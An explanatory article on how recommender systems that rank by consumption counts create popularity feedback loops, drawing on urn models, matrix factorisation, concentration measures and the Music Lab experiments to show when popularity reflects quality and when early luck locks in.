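# Popularity feedback loops in recommender systems and the drift toward majority taste

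## How recommenders learn from what people consume

A recommender is software that chooses which items a user sees, and in what order. Music services, shops, video platforms and news sites use recommenders because their catalogues are too large for anyone to look through. Many of these systems score an item largely by its *consumption count*, the number of times people have played, bought, read or clicked it. But people consume an item partly because a recommender showed it to them, so the count also reflects the recommender's earlier output.

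Suppose a music service has 100 listeners, 80 who like pop and 20 who like jazz, and each plays ten tracks a day. Without a recommender, they produce 800 pop plays and 200 jazz plays, and pop leads only because more listeners like it. Now suppose the service recommends its most-played tracks, all of them pop, to everyone. Listeners play the recommended track instead of their own choice with probability r = 0.2, called the *follow rate*. The pop listeners still play only pop, but the jazz listeners each play two pop tracks a day on average, so the totals become 840 and 160. The service uses these totals for its next ranking. Although nobody's taste has changed, pop now looks more popular and the jazz listeners' histories look more like everyone else's.

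This is a *popularity feedback loop*, in which consumption raises *exposure* (how often and how prominently users see an item) and exposure raises consumption. The jazz listeners showed *consumption drift*, meaning that what they play moved toward what the majority likes. This differs from a *preference change*, in which they would come to like pop. Any step can fail, since the service may not rank by counts, users may ignore what it shows them, and the tilt may settle instead of growing. In this example, it settles at 840 to 160 as long as r stays fixed.

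### Plays instead of ratings

Recommender systems predict what each user would enjoy by using known interactions between users and items to infer unknown ones (Fletcher, Ormosi and Savani, 2023, *Recommender Systems and Supplier Competition on Platforms*). These interactions include ratings and reviews, which researchers call explicit feedback, and clicks, purchases and hours of listening, which they call implicit feedback.

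Ratings are scarce, though they seem like better evidence because the user states an opinion. Music services generally have no numerical ratings, according to *Enhancing Music Recommendation with User Mood Input* (2026), and their users rarely press "like". Ploshkin, Baikalov and colleagues (2025), in *Yambda-5B*, released eleven months of records from a million users of Yandex Music, a Russian streaming service. The records hold 4.65 billion listens, 89 million likes and 11.6 million dislikes, or about 52 listens for every like and 400 for every dislike. These were fairly active users, because the sample left out anyone with fewer than ten recorded actions. Spotify, in its public explanation of its recommendations (updated in March 2026), lists searching, listening, skipping and saving as the actions that shape a listener's "taste profile". It also uses the behaviour of other users, so a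 search result that many people pick becomes more likely to reach others who search for similar things.

Records of what people consume are plentiful but hard to interpret. In *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, Hu, Koren and Volinsky built a television recommender from viewing records alone and explained why those records are ambiguous. Someone who never watched a show may dislike it or may never have heard of it, and someone who did watch may have been asleep or may have stayed on the channel after the previous programme. Repeat viewing can also mislead, because a viewer can watch a favourite film once and a series they only mildly like every week. Hu, Koren and Volinsky therefore treated a high viewing count as a sign of *confidence* that the user likes the item, rather than as a measure of how much they like it.

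### Where the counts enter

A small table of plays is enough to show how three common designs work. A tick means that the listener has played the track.

| Listener | Pop hit | Pop 2 | Pop 3 | Jazz 1 | Jazz 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| Ben | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Cem | ✓ | | ✓ | | |
| Dora | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| Eli | ✓ | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Gus | | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Fay | | | | ✓ | |
| **Total** | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

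What should the service play Fay next?

The crudest design **ranks items only by total plays**. It uses the totals in the bottom row, skips what Fay has already heard and gives her the pop hit, as it would any listener who had not heard it. A common variant gives recent plays more weight. According to *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems* (Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues, 2024), most research also measures an item's popularity by its number of recorded interactions. News sites often use such rankings, and Fletcher and colleagues add that personalised systems may fall back on them when they have too little information about a user.

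Personalised systems mostly rely on *collaborative filtering*, which recommends what people with similar histories consumed. The **neighbourhood** version first finds the listeners who share a track with Fay, in this case Eli and Gus. It then counts plays among those two only. Jazz 2 has two plays and the pop hit has one, so Fay gets Jazz 2. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, illustrate the method with a user called Joe. Three users liked the films he liked. All three also liked *Saving Private Ryan*, so the system recommends it first, followed by *Dune*, which two of them liked. This method still ranks items by popularity, but only within a small group. That may not be enough to protect someone like Fay from *popularity bias* (recommending popular items more often than users' own tastes warrant), since Eli's play of the pop hit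 still counts towards her recommendations.

Many services compare items instead of users. Two tracks count as neighbours if the same people play both, and the software looks for neighbours of the tracks in Fay's history.

**Matrix factorisation** gives every user and every item a short list of numbers, typically between 20 and 200, instead of using neighbours. It predicts a user's interest in an item by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose each list has only two entries, which could be read as "pop" and "jazz". Fay's list might be (0.1, 0.9), the pop hit's (1.0, 0.2) and Jazz 2's (0.1, 1.0). Her score for the hit is then 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, and her score for Jazz 2 is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.91. The software searches for the lists that best reproduce past consumption, and in a real system many of the entries have no meaning that a person could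 name.

In the version by Hu and colleagues, the target $p_{ui}$ is 1 if user $u$ has ever consumed item $i$ and 0 otherwise. Write $n_{ui}$ for the number of times that user consumed it, $x_u$ for the user's list and $y_i$ for the item's. The software then minimises

$$\sum_{u,i}(1+\alpha n_{ui})\,(p_{ui}-x_u\cdot y_i)^2+\lambda\Big(\sum_u\|x_u\|^2+\sum_i\|y_i\|^2\Big).$$

The first part adds up the squared prediction errors, each multiplied by a weight that grows with the play count. With α = 40, a value that worked well in their experiments, a track that Fay has played ten times has a weight of 401, and one she has never played has a weight of 1. The λ part keeps the numbers small to avoid fitting random noise in the data.

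An item's total across all users affects its predicted scores, even though the total isn't in this formula. If nobody has played a track, all its targets are zero, so its best-fitting list is all zeros and its predicted score is zero for every user, however good the track is. Each new listener moves the list away from zero, toward that listener's tastes. Services reduce this effect by also using facts about the item, such as its genre or sound.

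Large services now use much more complex systems. The *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes a single model that Yandex Music tested in place of more than fifteen separate candidate generators and the ranking models behind them. The model processes a listener's plays, skips and likes in order and generates the tracks to come next. It still learns from what people consume, because part of its training is to predict the next track in real listening histories. Tracks with many plays will tend to be the right answer more often.

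### Once round the cycle

Suppose Fay asks her smart speaker for music without naming any. Her listening history consists of one jazz track, so the service has little to go on and plays her a pop hit. She is cooking and lets it run. The service records a completed play, but it can't tell from that whether she enjoyed the song or was too busy to skip it. The Yandex team notes that music listening is largely passive in this way.

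Yandex's software groups a listener's plays into a session, holds the session for at least fifteen minutes, matches it with a log of the inputs the model had when it made its choice, and passes the result to the training process. Yandex updates the live model every ten minutes. The median time between a play and the release of a model trained on it is 45 minutes, and the 99th percentile is an hour.

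Suppose the service now recommends again, using the neighbourhood method on the table above with one new tick for Fay under the pop hit, which she didn't skip. The tick increases her neighbours, the listeners who share a track with her, from two to all six. Among those six, Pop 2 has three plays and Jazz 2 has two, so a service that simply counts plays recommends Pop 2 to her.

In the data that Ploshkin and colleagues released, 48.7% of listens and 42.3% of likes came from recommendations. A flag on each event shows whether the track was recommended or the user found it themselves, so a service could discount the recommended ones, but a plain count adds the two together.

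Yandex's pipeline discards listening that came from experimental models because it would otherwise "close a feedback loop with the training data", according to the *Sona Technical Report*. It keeps listening that the live model produced. The older recommender also influenced the new one through the pairs of tracks the team trained on to learn which tracks resemble each other. At least 220 million of those pairs were tracks that the existing recommender had served together, and only 20 million came from people's listening.

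The record of what people consume can also miss tastes that the recommendations never gave them a chance to show. Fletcher and colleagues observe that a streaming site that recommends only pop is unlikely to find out that someone likes jazz. Users can still search for jazz themselves, and about half of the listening on Yandex Music began without a recommendation.

### The taste map

Discussions of majority taste usually show who likes what on a *taste map*. In this example, the map is a line from 0, the smoothest pop, to 10, the wildest jazz. The eighty pop listeners are at 2 and the twenty jazz listeners are at 9. Tracks are placed on the same line, and listeners prefer the tracks nearest to them. The *mode* is the point where listeners are most concentrated, here 2. A *niche user* is anyone whose tastes are far from the mode, such as the listeners at 9.

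The most common taste, or mode, can differ from the average. The average position of these hundred listeners is 3.4, but none of them is there, and a recommender that aimed for it would please neither group very well. A track at 2 has eighty listeners close to it, so it starts with more plays than a track at 9, even if the two are equally good of their kind.

One dimension is rarely enough to describe people's tastes. Koren and colleagues map films on two axes, one running from serious to escapist and the other from films aimed at women to films aimed at men. Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, also use two dimensions in their simulations. They scatter fifty consumers and fifty products in a bell-shaped cloud, densest at the centre, and make a product less attractive the farther it lies from the consumer. In such a cloud, the most common taste is also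 the average taste, which makes the difference between the two easy to miss.

Services compute something similar for their own use. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The art and science of recommender systems*, Spotify places users and tracks in one shared space to work out how they relate. The match with the taste map is only rough, because matrix factorisation scores an item by multiplication rather than distance, so a track with large numbers in its list can outscore a nearer one.

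### Measuring concentration and overlap

*Concentration* is the degree to which a few items account for total consumption. Its most common measure is the Gini coefficient, which economists also use for inequality of wealth. The coefficient is based on the Lorenz curve, which ranks tracks from least to most played and plots the share of all plays that goes to the bottom 10% of tracks, the bottom 20%, and so on. If every track has the same number of plays, the curve is a straight diagonal. The Gini coefficient is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the total area under the diagonal. Four tracks with 25 plays each give a coefficient of 0, while four tracks with 70, 10, 10 and 10 plays give 0.45. In a large catalogue where one track has all the plays, the coefficient is close to 1.

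The Herfindahl–Hirschman index takes each item's share of consumption, squares it and adds up the squares. Four equal tracks give 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and the 70-10-10-10 split gives 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52. A single track with all the plays gives 1. (Competition economists often use percentages instead of fractions, in which case the maximum is 10,000.)

Adding four tracks that nobody plays to the 70-10-10-10 catalogue raises the Gini coefficient from 0.45 to 0.725 but leaves the Herfindahl–Hirschman index at 0.52. A service that keeps adding obscure music can therefore show a rising Gini coefficient without any change in what people listen to, so it helps to check which items each study counted before comparing their figures.

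*Homogenisation* means that users' consumption becomes more alike. Measures of concentration, such as the Gini coefficient, don't capture it, because users can have identical histories whether concentration is at its maximum, with everyone playing the same single track, or at 0, with everyone playing the whole catalogue evenly. The Jaccard index measures how alike two users' histories are by dividing the number of items that appear in both by the number that appear in at least one. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for the same set of items, and it ignores how many times each item was played.

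Before her evening in the kitchen, Fay had a Jaccard index of 0 with Ana and 1/2 with Gus. With the pop hit in her history, her index with each of them is 1/3. A recommender can also use the index to give closer neighbours' votes more weight. Weighted this way, the votes for Fay's next track come to 1.00 for Jazz 2 and 0.92 for Pop 2, so she would get the jazz track after all.

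## What a consumption count says about quality

A track can have a high consumption count because it is good, because it suits a lot of people, or because the service has shown it to everyone who opened the app. *Quality* means how much an item is worth to the people who consume it, regardless of how many do. A wonderful jazz record with twenty possible listeners can be of higher quality than a passable pop song with eighty, but it will probably have fewer plays.

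Roughly, the three causes multiply:

$$\text{count} \approx \text{exposure} \times \text{share of users the item suits} \times \text{chance that such a user consumes it}$$

Exposure here is the number of times the service has shown the item. Quality mostly affects the last factor.

### An example with two items

Suppose a service shows items X and Y once each to the same 1,000 users, and nobody consumes an item that doesn't suit them.

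| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Times shown | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Users it suits | 100 | 600 |
| Plays | 90 | 180 |
| Plays per exposure | 9% | 18% |
| Plays per user it suits | 90% | 30% |

Y has twice as many plays as X. Both items had the same exposure, so dividing by exposure doesn't change that ratio. X ranks first only in the last row, which shows the rate within each item's own audience.

If the service had shown X three times as often, to 3,000 users with the same mix of tastes, X would have 270 plays and would lead only because of the extra promotion. Dividing plays by exposure would put Y back in front. Correcting for exposure therefore removes the error caused by unequal promotion but not the one caused by unequal audiences. Researchers have subtler statistical corrections, but these also aim to correct for unequal promotion.

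Whether the second one is an error depends on what the service uses the count for. If it must show everyone the same single item, Y is a sensible choice because twice as many people will use it. But it would be wrong to conclude that Y is better, or to keep showing Y to the hundred people who would rather have X.

The last row is also hard to obtain, because the service sees only 180 plays from 1,000 showings. An audience of 600 with a 30% rate would produce that result, but so would an audience of 200 with a 90% rate, and then Y would be level with X. To tell these apart, the service needs other evidence of whom Y suits. Listening histories can help, but they partly reflect the service's earlier recommendations.

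The formula is only rough because it assumes that exposure reaches fans and everyone else equally. If the service shows X only to its 100 fans, plays per exposure jump from 9% to 90%, and X itself hasn't changed. Cañamares and Castells (2018), in *Should I Follow the Crowd?*, allow for this by treating the two groups separately. For any item,

$$p(\text{consumed})=p(\text{likes})\,p(\text{seen}\mid\text{likes})\,p(\text{consumed}\mid\text{seen, likes})+\dots$$

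where the dots stand for the same product for users who don't like the item. "Seen" means that the user knows the item exists, whether through a recommender, an advertisement or a friend.

Even the rate within an audience is an imperfect measure of quality, because a play doesn't show how much the user valued it. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models popular items that everyone likes mildly and niche items that a few people love. Suppose a popular item is worth 1 to everyone, while a niche item is worth 9 to a tenth of users and −1 to the rest. If the platform offers one item at a time, then under the paper's choice rule users take the popular item 73% of the time and fans take the niche item over 99.9% of the time. Fans get nine times as much value from the niche item but click it only about a third more often. The paper also compares a platform that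 maximises clicks, and so never shows niche items when their audience is tiny, with one that tries both kinds on each user and adapts. In one calculation, the second platform had 0.12% less engagement but gave users 53% more value.

High engagement can also be a bad sign. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) gives two reasons. Content can be moreish, or it can take longer than necessary to do its job, like a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough.

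### When popularity is good evidence

None of this makes counts useless. How much they reveal depends on how far people agree, and Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, have a compact way to express that. They write the value of item $n$ to user $i$ as

$$x_{i,n}=v_{i,n}+\beta v_n,$$

where $v_{i,n}$ is personal taste, $v_n$ is the part that everyone shares, and β is the weight of the shared part. If the two parts vary equally across items, the correlation between two users' valuations is β²/(1+β²), which is 0 at β = 0, 0.5 at β = 1 and 0.96 at β = 5. At the high end, an item that suits one user suits nearly all of them, so audience size hardly matters and a count under equal exposure comes close to a quality ranking. Phone chargers are probably near that end. Novels aren't.

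Counts are also very easy to keep, since a service needs only one number per item and no information about the user. Klimashevskaia and colleagues point out that better or cheaper products will sell more, and that people see nothing wrong with newspapers printing best-seller lists. On two standard collections of film ratings, from MovieLens and Netflix, a plain popularity ranking was about half as accurate as personalised methods. Ji, Sun and Zhang (2020), in *A Re-visit of the Popularity Baseline in Recommender Systems*, improved the ranking's accuracy on MovieLens by 70% or more just by counting what was popular when each user was choosing, instead of over the whole data set.

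These accuracy figures are somewhat suspect because the test data come from the same users, who found films through the same advertisements and recommendations. Cañamares and Castells worked out when popularity would be accurate. If a user's chance of rating an item depends only on whether they like it, popularity gives the best ranking that a service can show to everyone. If discovery is unrelated to liking, as when marketing budgets decide what people hear, popularity usually still beats a random ranking. If promotion is also much more uneven than appeal, popularity is about as good as random. The best ranking in this analysis puts the items that most people like first, so even under ideal conditions a count measures how many people like an item.

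They then collected data without the usual bias by having about 1,000 people each listen to about 100 tracks, drawn at random from the streaming service Deezer. The listeners said whether they liked each track and whether they had heard it before. With these random exposures, ranking by popularity came close to the best shared ranking. The researchers also ranked the tracks using only the answers about music people already knew, which is more like the data a service has. This popularity ranking looked accurate when tested on known music, but when it was tested on all the answers, its top recommendation was slightly worse than a random one.

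Their formula for the best ranking suggests one way that ranking by popularity could do worse than random. Recommenders normally skip what a user has already rated, so a hit can be a poor recommendation if most of the people who like it already know it. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people like a hit, and 370 of them already know it, as do 100 of the people who dislike it. Of the remaining 530 people, 30 (6%) would like it. If 100 people like an obscure track and only ten people, all among those 100, have heard it, then 90 of the remaining 990 (9%) would like it.

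### A model of quality against popularity

Users compare the items a recommender shows them, and their comparisons could eventually bring the best items to the top. *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets* (Gaeta, Garetto and colleagues, 2022) uses a model to find out when this happens.

In the basic version, all users agree on the quality ranking, though nobody knows it in advance. Users arrive one at a time. Each inspects K different items, picks the best of them and adds one to its count. The system draws those K items at random, with a probability proportional to $r^{-\alpha}$ for the item in place $r$ of the popularity ranking. At α = 0, popularity makes no difference. At α = 1, the most popular item is twice as likely to be the first one drawn as the second most popular, and a hundred times as likely as the item in hundredth place. (The process is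 a kind of urn model, in which each pick can make its own repetition more likely.)

Take 100 films and users who inspect two each, and suppose the second-best film has got ahead of the best one by luck. The rules of the model then give these shares of the next picks:

| α | Second-best film, now first | Best film, now second | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.98% | 2.00% | The best film slowly catches up |
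| 0.5 | 10.1% | 7.5% | The second-best film stays ahead |
| 3 | 37% | 63% | The best film overtakes |

The middle row is surprising. The best film wins every comparison it appears in, but at α = 0.5 users see the second-best film more often, and nearly always next to a worse film. At α = 3, most users see the two films side by side and choose the better one.

Gaeta and colleagues therefore call α between 0 and 1 the harmful range. Users can still correct the ranking in this range by inspecting more items, but the number they need to inspect grows without limit as the catalogue grows. With 100 films and α around 0.5, they need to inspect at least nine. Above α = 1, a fixed and usually small number is enough, however large the catalogue. But strong popularity weighting also concentrates picks on one film. At α = 3, the best film gets about 98% of all picks once it reaches first place. With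 no popularity weighting, the best film eventually comes first, but the average pick is only about two-thirds of the way up the quality ranking.

The failures start at the top of the ranking. With ten items, α = 1 and K = 2, four final orders are possible, and they differ only in how they arrange the best three items, so bad items still rank low. Such failures aren't rare, even when all items start with equal counts. The model also generously assumes that users judge perfectly among the items they inspect. If half or more of them choose whichever item is currently ranked first, the best item isn't guaranteed to lead, however carefully the others choose.

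All of this assumes a single quality ranking. In work they describe as preliminary, Gaeta and colleagues also tried ten items with up to three equally large groups of users, each with its own randomly chosen ranking. More inspection still improved the average quality, as perceived by each group, of what people chose. Adding groups tended to lower it, because no shared popularity ranking can suit people who want very different things. With two groups, several final rankings usually remained possible even when users inspected many items.

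If everyone in the three-group case could inspect all ten items, each user would pick their own favourite. Two of the groups have the same favourite, so it would get two-thirds of the picks, and the third group's favourite would get one-third. The ranking would measure the size of each item's audience, even though no user had made a mistake.

The definition of quality can hide this. Gaeta and colleagues cite a 2015 study by G. Stoddard, which found that popularity on Reddit and the technology news site Hacker News reflected quality fairly strongly. Stoddard defined an article's quality as the number of votes it would get if equal numbers of users saw each article. This corresponds to plays per exposure, so Y would count as better than X. The study is good evidence that exposure hadn't distorted the rankings much on those sites, but it doesn't address audience size.

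### Ratings from people who chose the item

A count records what people chose, while an average rating records what they thought of their choices afterwards. The average also divides by the number of raters, so a large audience gives an item no automatic advantage. Cañamares and Castells found that average ratings were often a better guide than counts when they tested both on unbiased data.

The people who rate an item are not a random sample. *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024) describes two stages of selection. People who expect to like something are more likely to buy it (acquisition bias), and buyers with middling experiences are less likely to write a review (underreporting bias). A mediocre jazz record that only devoted jazz fans buy can therefore score higher than a good pop record that all kinds of people try.

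*Alone, Together*, by the economist Tommaso Bondi, models buyers who learn from such reviews and then write their own. In the model, reviews give a relative advantage to lower-quality and more polarising products, because only people with a strong taste for those products buy them. Consumption counts do nearly the opposite, favouring whatever suits the most people. An earlier version of the paper found strong support for the model's predictions in Goodreads book ratings.

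A prize can change a book's ratings by changing who reads it. Chicago Booth describes a study by Sharkey and Kovács of 32 pairs of books, each pairing the winner of a major award with a nominee that didn't win. Winning was associated with a particularly sharp fall in reader ratings, which they attribute to the prize attracting readers with more varied tastes. For example, if 100 early readers give a book an average of 4.5 stars and the prize attracts 300 more who average 3.5, the book's rating drops to 3.75.

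Ratings depend on buyers' experience as well as their taste. Bondi, Rossi and Stevens (2025), in *Research*, report that experienced buyers tend to choose better products and also rate more strictly, so the better product can end up with the lower score. A reader therefore has to know something about who wrote the reviews. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from Reviews*, study the conditions under which buyers who reason correctly about past reviews can still learn a product's quality despite this selection.

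*Beyond the Stars* (Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 97% of participants rated the task they had completed. Participants were either under 30 or over 50, and each chose one of two paid pop-culture quizzes or a safe payment. In some markets the same quiz was easier for both age groups, and in others each group did better on a different quiz. Each kind of market had 14 separate sequences of 30 people, who entered one at a time and saw the average star rating and the number of ratings from those before them.

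Ratings raised earnings when both age groups did better on the same quiz. When the groups did better on different quizzes, average earnings didn't change, but in sequences whose ratings favoured one quiz, the age group suited to that quiz gained relative to the other. Near-complete reviewing wasn't enough to raise average earnings in that case, because the average rating still pooled people suited to different quizzes. Showing each age group only its own ratings raised average earnings. The experimenters could do that because they had designed the quizzes around age, whereas a music service has to work out what divides its listeners.

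## How counts reinforce themselves

Two tracks can end up with very different play counts even when the same people could play either one and like them almost equally. Suppose a group of jazz listeners with identical tastes chooses between two tracks, Amber and Blue. Without recommendations, they play Amber with probability p and Blue otherwise. Fleder and Hosanagar add a recommender to this set-up and calculate how plays divide between the two tracks.

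### The two-urn model

The first urn represents the listeners' own tastes and holds amber and blue balls, a fraction p of which are amber. The second urn represents the service's record of past plays and starts with one ball of each colour.

Each listener draws a ball from the first urn to get her own choice, then puts it back. The service recommends whichever track has more balls in the second urn, or tosses a coin if the tracks are tied. She follows the recommendation with probability r and otherwise keeps her own choice. The service then adds a ball in the colour of the track she played to the second urn before the next listener arrives.

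While Blue leads, Amber gets a play only when a listener who had drawn Amber ignores the recommendation, which has probability p(1−r). While Amber leads, it also gets every play that follows a recommendation, so the probability is p(1−r) + r. Neither probability depends on the size of the lead, so Amber's share of all plays settles at p(1−r) if Blue stays ahead for good, and at p(1−r) + r if Amber does.

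Amber's lower share, p(1−r), is possible only if it is below ½, because Amber can't trail forever with more than half of the plays. If p(1−r) is ½ or more, which means p ≥ 1/(2(1−r)), Amber always ends up in the lead, however far behind it falls. Similarly, Blue always wins if p(1−r) + r is ½ or less. Between these limits, either track can win.

| p | r | Amber's share if it trails | Amber's share if it leads | How often Amber wins |
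|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.25 | (can't last) | 0.93 | Always |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 81% |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 73% |
| 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.89 | 52% |

In the report's opening example, p = 0.8 and r = 0.2, so pop's 84% is the only share that can last.

The table shows two effects. In every row, the recommender can enlarge a lead, because the leading track gets a fraction r of the plays that would have gone to its rival. In the last three rows, early chance can also decide which track leads. The less-liked track can keep a lead only if the follow rate r exceeds 1 − 1/(2p), where p is the better-liked track's share without recommendations. This threshold is 17% for a 60-40 split in tastes, 29% for 70-30 and 44% for 90-10. A service whose users rarely follow recommendations can therefore exaggerate the popularity of its hits and still rank them correctly.

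The first effect has a ceiling as long as r is fixed. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) argues that the average popularity of recommended items rises with every round. It assumes that recommendations are always more popular than what users already consume, so following them raises the average in the data, and the next recommendations start from that higher average. This conclusion holds only if the gap between recommendations and data doesn't shrink faster than the data's average rises. Even then, the average popularity of recommended items can rise in every round and still level off. Levelling off may take a while, though. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), which ran simulations on real data sets with a fixed follow rate, the variety in individual users' consumption declined over time under every recommender tested.

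### How early luck becomes permanent

To see where the 73% comes from, follow the gap between the two tracks' plays, which changes by one with each play. Suppose the leader wins each play with probability h, and let q be the chance that a lead of one ever disappears. Either the next play goes to the rival, or the lead grows to two and then has to shrink by one twice, so

$$q=(1-h)+hq^2,$$

and when h is above ½ the solution that applies is q = (1−h)/h.

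With p = 0.7 and r = 0.5, Amber gets 85% of plays while it leads, so a one-play Amber lead has an 18% chance of eventually disappearing. Blue gets 65% of plays while it leads, so a one-play Blue lead has a 54% chance of disappearing. After a tie, the next play goes to Amber with probability 0.6. A tie is therefore followed by a permanent Amber lead with probability 0.6 × 0.82 = 0.49, by a permanent Blue lead with probability 0.4 × 0.46 = 0.18, and otherwise by another tie. Amber's overall chance of taking the permanent lead is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.18), or 73%.

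A lead quickly becomes hard to reverse. If Blue gets ten plays ahead, Amber's chance of ever catching up is 0.54 to the tenth power, or about 0.2%. Blue then keeps 65% of the plays indefinitely, although only three in ten listeners would have chosen it. This is *path dependence*, meaning that the final result depends on the order of early events as well as on what people like.

Most of this is not visible in averages. If many identical services started with p = 0.7 and r = 0.5, Amber's share would be either 35% or 85% on each service, but its average share across them would be 71%, almost the same as with no recommender. In the last row of the table, the average falls from 55% to 53%.

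Both effects depend on the recommender always showing the leader. Suppose it instead recommended each track in proportion to its share of past plays. If Amber's share so far is x, its chance of getting the next play is p(1−r) + rx. This is a weighted average of p and x, so the share drifts back to p. More plays still bring more exposure, but the effect of early luck fades (slowly, if r is high), and the recommender doesn't change the long-run share.

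Actual services are probably closer to the first rule, because they show short lists. Zeng, Yeung and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling mutual feedback between users and recommender systems*, found that collaborative filtering could concentrate consumption more than if users chose items in proportion to their popularity. Users choosing by popularity can pick any item, but the simulated recommender showed each user only twenty, and many users got the same ones.

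### The Music Lab experiments

A real market runs only once, so nobody can check whether a hit would succeed again. To test this, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, ran the same market several times in parallel. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by bands that almost nobody had heard of. Visitors could listen to a song, rate it and then download it.

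The 14,341 participants were mostly young Americans, split between two experiments. In each, the website randomly assigned about 1,400 people to an independent group and about 700 to each of eight "worlds". The independent group saw only the names of bands and songs. People in a world also saw how many times earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song, with all counts starting at zero. In the first experiment, each person saw the songs in a grid in random order. In the second, the worlds showed the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top.

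*Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports that in the first experiment, people who saw counts had about a 20% chance of listening to the currently most popular song and about a 7% chance of listening to an average one. With the sorted list, the chance was almost 50% for the top song and about 5% for a middling one.

Downloads became more concentrated as well. The Gini coefficient ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 across the first eight worlds, which had unsorted lists, and from 0.45 to 0.56 across the second eight, which had sorted lists. It was 0.19 for the independent group in the second experiment. Sorting may not explain the whole difference between the two sets of worlds, because the layout also changed and the share of women among participants rose from 36% to 74%. Within each experiment, though, downloads were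 more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group.

Success was also less predictable. Salganik and colleagues measured unpredictability as the difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds, averaged over all pairs of worlds and all songs. Seeing counts increased this figure in both experiments. It was about 50% higher with the sorted list than with the random order, though a gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The songs that the independent group liked best rarely did badly and the ones it liked least rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

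These results are strong evidence that visible counts enlarge a lead, but weaker evidence that chance decides which song leads, because a song's share can vary a lot between worlds even if it ranks first in all of them. In the second experiment, one song was the most popular in seven of the eight worlds.

Salganik and Watts later repeated the sorted-list experiment with 2,930 older and more international participants. Inequality in the worlds was similar, but the outcomes seemed more predictable. The researchers suspect this was because people who saw counts listened to 7.2 songs each, compared with 3.5 before, so good songs were less likely to go unnoticed. That would fit Gaeta and colleagues' finding that users who inspect more items can correct a ranking. The new audience also had different favourites. The acoustic ballad "Life's Mystery" finished in the bottom half in six of the eight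 earlier worlds but came fifth and sixth in the two new ones.

### Can a false lead last?

In a further experiment, reported in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts let two worlds run for a while, then swapped the download counts and positions of the most and least popular songs, the second and the 47th, and so on through all 24 pairs. New visitors saw the false counts, and their downloads added to them.

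The false ranking at first led people to download the promoted songs more than they otherwise would have. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019), a reanalysis of the experiment, examines what happened next. In 20 of the 24 pairs, the swap had promoted the song that the independent group liked less, and in all 20 the better-liked song then gained ground in both worlds. Among the second half of visitors, the original number one, which had restarted at the bottom of the page, had 75 downloads to the false number one's 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other. The experiment ended while many songs were still catching up, so it can't show whether all of them would have recovered.

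The original worlds moved in the same direction. Van de Rijt compared each world's song ranking with the independent group's for the first and second halves of downloads. The average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.78 in the first experiment and from 0.57 to 0.66 in the second, and it increased in 15 of the 16 worlds. Random samples of the independent group's own downloads gave correlations of 0.79 and 0.75 for the later halves, so the worlds with sorted lists, in the second experiment, were still below that benchmark.

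Van de Rijt argues that an inferior option can keep its lead only if the next person chooses it with a probability at least as high as its share of past choices. Suppose 15% of people would choose it on their own, but 95% of the first arrivals happened to choose it. If the next group weighs its own taste against the crowd's and chooses it 55% of the time, the group after that sees a smaller majority and is less influenced by it, so the option's share keeps falling. In the urn model with p = 0.7 and r = 0.5, Blue meets the condition because it wins 65% of plays even when it has only 51% of past plays. Real crowds in the experiments he reviewed generally didn't meet it.

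He also ran a new experiment with 5,068 people, who made seven choices between two options, such as two wallpapers or two pieces of music. Without counts, between 31% and 41% chose the less popular option. He then showed other participants counts that began with about 93% for that option. The first hundred of them chose it roughly half the time, but in all seven cases the option that people preferred without counts ended up with a majority.

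Everyone in that condition could see both options. A smaller group of 550 people saw only what two randomly drawn predecessors had chosen, along with the counts. If both predecessors had picked the same option, the software recorded it again without asking the participant. When the predecessors differed, an even split in people's choices would have kept the shares the same on average, so an option grows when it wins more than half of these choices. On two of the seven questions, the option that was less popular without counts won 54% and 55% of choices, up from 40% and 31% in the group without them, and it locked in.

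The evidence suggests that a false lead lasts when popularity controls what people see, and tends to fade when people merely learn what is popular. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) similarly found that in the Music Lab data, other people's downloads affected which songs participants tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. A recommender is therefore riskier than a bestseller list, because the recommender chooses what to show.

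In all these experiments, "better-liked" means chosen by more people when nobody can see the counts, so self-correction restores the majority's choice.

### Boredom, fading counts and new arrivals

The urn model assumes that listeners never tire of the same two tracks. If bored listeners ignored half the recommendations they would otherwise have followed, r would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. With p = 0.7, Amber would then win 52.5% of plays even while trailing, so Blue could not keep a lead, and Amber would settle at 77.5% instead of 85%. A modest amount of boredom can therefore stop chance from deciding which track leads in the long run, while still leaving Amber with more than the 70% of plays it would get without recommendations.

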